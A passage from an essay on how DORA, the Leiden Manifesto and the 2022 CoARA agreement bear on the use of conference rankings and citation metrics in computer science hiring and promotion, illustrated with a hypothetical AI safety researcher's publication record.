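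These departments used the CRA's authority to explain conference publication to colleagues in other fields. That helps a researcher with papers at NeurIPS, or even SaTML, but doesn't help much with a workshop paper. Florida State's department also has a list of top conferences, so a department can respect the memo and still prefer famous venues.

There is much less evidence that departments have adopted the limits in the 2015 memo. Of the departmental criteria described so far, Oregon State's come closest, but although letter writers receive only three chosen papers, the department can still consider the rest of the record. Colorado Springs instead sets a minimum number of publications.

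Other departments may have a formal cap, and some committees probably focus on a few papers even without one. A candidate can't rely on this, but can prepare for it by naming two or three papers in the research statement and explaining what each one changed.

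## The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment and later agreements

The advice to judge candidates by a few papers also comes from outside computer science. Universities, funders and individual researchers can sign general agreements that commit them to something similar. The best known is the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA). It was written with journals in mind, which leaves a gap in computer science, where conference grades serve much the same purpose as journal metrics do elsewhere.

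### A declaration about journals

DORA began on 16 December 2012, when a group of journal editors and publishers met during the annual meeting of the American Society for Cell Biology in San Francisco. They were worried about the journal impact factor, roughly the average number of citations a journal's papers from the previous two years receive in one year. The *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* explains that the impact factor was originally a tool to help librarians choose journals to buy.

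Such an average can be a poor guide to any one paper. Suppose a journal publishes 100 papers in two years. The next year, five of them receive 100 citations each and the other 95 receive one each. The impact factor is 595/100, or about 6, although 95% of the papers received only one citation. DORA also objects that editors can manipulate the impact factor and that the data behind it are not public.

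The declaration, published in 2013, makes 18 recommendations. The first, addressed to everyone, is not to use journal-based metrics as a substitute for the quality of an article, to assess a scientist's contributions, or to make hiring, promotion and funding decisions. The declaration also recommends that institutions and funders state their criteria for assessing researchers openly, make clear that a paper's content matters much more than publication metrics or the name of the journal, and consider datasets and software. Researchers who sit on committees are advised to base their assessments on content.

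The declaration never mentions conferences, so a department could ban impact factors, keep a list of A* conferences and still comply with the wording of the first recommendation. This would hardly be in its spirit, because the venue's reputation would still replace a judgement of the paper. In Poland, for example, a paper at an A* conference earns 200 points whether or not anyone cites it.

Acceptance at NeurIPS deserves some weight as evidence about the paper itself, because several reviewers read it and an area chair recommended it. But journals review papers too, and DORA still objects to judging a paper by its journal. Some conference grades also come from the same kind of statistic as the impact factor. Brazil's computing committee, for instance, used h5-indices to match its conference grades to those of journals.

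Under the Colorado Springs rule, a paper can count as "significant" because its venue has an h-index of at least 20, which is the kind of shortcut DORA opposes. It can also qualify with 30 citations of its own, which DORA's first recommendation allows. A committee that looked only at those citations would still fall short of what DORA asks of institutions, because it would not have considered the paper's content.

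DORA's *Guidance on the responsible use of quantitative indicators in research assessment* (2024) covers several other measures, though not conference lists. It warns that citations often take years to become a reliable signal, so they are poorly suited to judging recent work or comparing people at different career stages. An organisation that uses the h-index should be able to explain what it shows about an individual and how it allows for age, discipline and career breaks. The guidance considers field-weighted citation impact, a common field-normalised measure, unsuitable for individuals. A few highly cited papers can distort the average for a small set, so the guidance recommends the measure only for large sets, typically of thousands of papers.

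### The Leiden Manifesto

The Leiden Manifesto, published in *Nature* in 2015 by Hicks, Wouters and other specialists in measuring research, sets out ten principles for evaluating research. It is more favourable to metrics than DORA is, and accepts them as support for expert judgement if the people being evaluated can check the data and evaluators allow for differences between fields.

Unlike DORA, the manifesto mentions computer science, and says evaluators should count conference papers in that field. It also shows how much the choice of database matters with the example of some computer scientists who had an h-index of about 10 in Web of Science but 20 to 30 in Google Scholar. Hicks and Wouters consider reading a researcher's work much more appropriate than relying on one number.

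For comparisons between fields, they prefer percentiles to averages, which a single highly cited paper can dominate. An evaluator checks whether a paper is in, say, the top 10% of its field by citations, instead of dividing its citations by the field's average. Suppose the threshold is 60 citations for every paper in the example dossier. Three of the ten papers (1, 2 and 8) would then qualify. If paper 8 had 3,100 citations instead of 310, the dossier's average would rise from 59.3 to 338.3, but the share in the top 10% would stay at 30%.

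The manifesto also warns that measures change behaviour. During the 1990s, an Australian university's research funding depended mostly on how many papers it published, and by 2000 each paper in a refereed journal was worth about 800 Australian dollars. Researchers published more, but in less-cited journals. Australia introduced a more complex assessment, ERA, in 2010 to put more emphasis on quality. However, ERA once gave official weight to CORE's conference ratings, which are also a crude measure.

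### The 2022 European agreement

Science Europe's *Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment* (2022) appeared on 20 July 2022. The organisations that sign it belong to, or support, the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), and they accept ten commitments. Three of these affect the measures that computer science departments use:

- Assessment should rely mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at its centre and numbers in a supporting role.
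- Organisations should abandon inappropriate uses of publication metrics. These include using the h-index as a proxy for quality and judging work by metrics "relating to publication venue, format or language".
- The criteria behind rankings of universities should not affect how organisations assess individual researchers.

CoARA's *The Commitments* closes most of the gap in DORA because its wording covers metrics relating to publication venues. An ICORE grade is such a metric, even though it rates a conference rather than a journal. The word "format" might also cover a rule that gives every workshop paper zero points, though a department could reply that the rule reflects the lighter review of workshop papers, not their format.

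The commitment on rankings was written for international university rankings, but the same reasoning applies to CSRankings. A department would be using a ranking's criteria to assess a person if it preferred a candidate because their past papers would raise the department's position. CoARA also cautions institutions that advertising their rank encourages people to confuse rank with research quality.

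The agreement still respects signatories' autonomy and lets them use numbers where these are "meaningful and relevant". A department could claim that a conference list meets this test, but giving points only because a paper appeared at a listed conference would be hard to defend.

### Who has signed, and what computer science departments do

DORA has about 27,600 signatories in 175 countries, by its own count. The total includes both individuals and organisations, and some of the organisations are journals, so it does not show how many universities have changed their rules. Organisations can join CoARA as full members or as signatories, and both publicly endorse its ten commitments. CESAER, an association of European universities of science and technology, has signed DORA and encouraged its members to do the same. In January 2026, *High-Level EU Presidency Conference on Reforming Research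 Assessment* (Anand, 2026) reported a joint statement by DORA and CoARA on aligning their principles.

Four computing schools in Australia, where the ICORE list began, have applied DORA directly to conference rankings: those at the Australian National University, Melbourne, New South Wales and Sydney. The Australian Computing Research Alliance's *Joint Statement on Rankings in Computer Science* (2022) strongly discourages including venue rankings in applications for jobs and promotion. The schools accept that rankings can help newcomers find good places to publish, but see little value in using them to compare research areas, because the rankings do not distinguish specialist venues from general ones.

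The alliance asks evaluators to read an applicant's key publications and to recognise that some of the best research, especially in new or interdisciplinary fields, occasionally appears first at a peer-reviewed workshop. This recommendation favours the example researcher, whose most cited paper fits that description. But the alliance is informal and its statement is advice, so a promotion committee at one of the four universities could still look up the grades.

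The University of Cambridge has signed the declaration, so its *Application for Promotion* bars candidates from calling a journal "top tier" or "high impact", or suggesting that any "other dissemination outlet" is superior. This presumably includes conferences, so an applicant could list a NeurIPS paper but not describe NeurIPS as a leading conference. The university promises to assess the quality and impact of the research, not where it appeared or how many outputs there are.

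Guidance from Cambridge's School of Technology, which includes the computer science department, is narrower. The University of Cambridge's *Specific Considerations for Key Research Exercises (DORA)* tells departments not to include lists of target journals in probation criteria for new staff. A list of target conferences would go against the purpose of this guidance, but the wording covers only journals and criteria informed by journal-level metrics.

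### A signatory that still uses conference lists

Spain's national evaluation agency, ANECA, joined both DORA and CoARA in 2023. Its research commission, CNEAI, evaluates university professors' research over six-year periods, and a positive result raises their pay. The current criteria, set out in CNEAI's *Resolución de 10 de diciembre de 2025* (2025), combine the reformers' ideas with a preference for recognised venues.

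Applicants submit five contributions and briefly explain why each is important. They can cite numbers, such as citation counts that exclude self-citations, but must put them in context. They must also state what they did on joint work, which would show readers what the example researcher did on the eight-author ICML paper. A database listing can support the case for a paper but does not automatically lead to a positive rating.

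For computing, however, the commission prefers papers from conferences "of proven quality" or on prestigious reference lists. An applicant with a SaTML paper could try to prove the conference's quality, but would have more to prove than an applicant whose conference is on a respected list. Under the criteria, content and impact always take priority, so the list should not decide the result, though it still gives evaluators a convenient place to start.

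The example researcher has more trouble with the commission's limit on "extraordinary" contributions, a category that includes conference papers, datasets and technological developments. The commission accepts at most three of these from people in computing. The researcher has six conference papers but only one journal article, in TMLR, so four contributions would count toward the required five. The researcher would need another article or a patent, unless the commission accepted fewer contributions because the work was exceptionally important.

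Paper 8 would probably not qualify as a conference paper, because the commission prefers conference papers published in accredited outlets. If the work included a dataset and it was in a suitable repository, the researcher could submit the dataset instead, and it would take one of the three places.

Citation numbers are still important in preparing these cases. A library guide from Miguel Hernández University, UMH (2025), shows applicants in science and engineering how to look up an article's citation count and percentile. Using these numbers is compatible with DORA if they support an argument about the work, but evaluators with many applications may be tempted to read the numbers first.

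### Whether signing changes decisions

Signing a declaration takes little effort, and even a new written rule is not evidence that a committee hires differently. *Changing how we evaluate research is difficult, but not impossible*, an article in the journal eLife, argues that declarations need clear guidance and tangible goals to produce reform. It proposes that institutions study the obstacles, experiment with different approaches, agree on a shared vision when they revise their policies, and explain that vision on campus.

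The University of Exeter's *Responsible use of research metrics in academic promotions* (2024) gives promotion assessors guidance on metrics and notes that irresponsible use does the most harm in recruitment and promotion. Like the Cambridge rules, this guidance is evidence that universities can change their instructions after signing, but it is much weaker evidence that outcomes change.

Measuring the effect of signing would require comparing universities that signed with similar ones that did not. Suppose papers at A* conferences made up 60% of new computer science professors' publications before their universities signed and 50% afterwards. If the share fell from 60% to 52% at similar universities that never signed, signing would explain at most two of the ten percentage points. Even those two might come from other differences between the universities, since those that signed may already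 have been changing their habits. CoARA asks its members to evaluate their reforms and share data, which could make such a comparison possible.

Universities in China and Brazil have continued to grade papers by venue after national bodies called for more attention to the work itself, which is a reason for caution about how much such reforms change evaluation.

### Favouritism and the cost of reading

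The best argument for keeping metrics is that they protect outsiders. A committee that relies on its own reading and on letters can favour people its members know, and can always justify the choice afterwards. If a candidate from a little-known university has 500 citations, the committee must at least explain them away. This matters in computer science, where few people get a faculty post at a more prestigious university than the one where they trained.

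Hicks and Wouters partly accept this argument, since they think numbers can be used to challenge bias in peer review. But citations are biased too. DORA's guidance points out that well-known researchers attract more citations for similar work, and that citation patterns disadvantage women. An outsider may therefore have few citations for the same reason that the committee overlooks them.

Conference acceptance may protect outsiders better than citations do. Reviewers at the main machine learning conferences normally do not see authors' names, though they can sometimes guess them or find a preprint. For an unknown candidate, an ICML paper could therefore be fairer evidence than 50 citations. But DORA and CoARA object more firmly to judging papers by venue than to considering their citations, so a committee could follow both agreements and discard the evidence that helps such a candidate most.

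A sensible compromise is to read the work first and then use the numbers to check for mistakes. If a committee had placed the example researcher near the bottom of its list, the 310 citations to paper 8 would be a reason to look again. The preprint *On the responsible use of metrics and indicators in research assessment* similarly proposes keeping indicators that are transparent, reproducible and free of proprietary data, but always alongside an in-depth qualitative evaluation.

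Written cases also take time. A Cambridge promotion application can run to 30 pages, so a panel with 20 applicants could have 600 pages to read before it looked at any of their papers. CoARA acknowledges that qualitative assessment may require extra effort, and says organisations should provide money or staff for the reform and give reviewers career credit for the work. This is reasonable for promotions, but it does not solve the problem for a hiring committee with several hundred applicants.

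Critics can also object that written cases are hard to compare and reward people who are good at promoting themselves. Asking everyone the same questions would help. The Australian alliance suggests starting with the questions from Britain's national research assessment, which cover the importance of the problem, the approach, and how others have built on the result. Candidates who claim to have changed their field would then have to name the people who used their work. Readers would still need enough expertise to tell whether the claims were true.

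Cambridge's ban on praising venues may lead panel members from other fields to undervalue conference papers. Computer scientists have spent decades explaining to colleagues from other fields that a conference paper can be as good as a journal article. If applicants cannot say that NeurIPS is selective, a chemist on the panel may assume that a NeurIPS paper is a minor talk. The department could prevent this by explaining how conference review works without ranking one conference above another.

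### What a safety researcher would gain

If a committee followed these agreements, the example researcher could make paper 8 the centre of an application. The SaTML and FAccT papers would no longer be at a disadvantage for appearing at conferences that are missing from a list. A researcher who had built a widely used safety benchmark could also present the dataset or software as an achievement in its own right. Someone with mainly NeurIPS and ICML papers would gain much less, and might lose some of the benefit of those conferences' names.

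The agreements would help less with work that few people cite. If a committee stopped using conference grades and relied more on citations, a conceptual paper at a small workshop could go from having no grade to having a low citation count. Its author would benefit only if someone on the committee, or an independent letter writer, understood the paper well enough to explain why it mattered.
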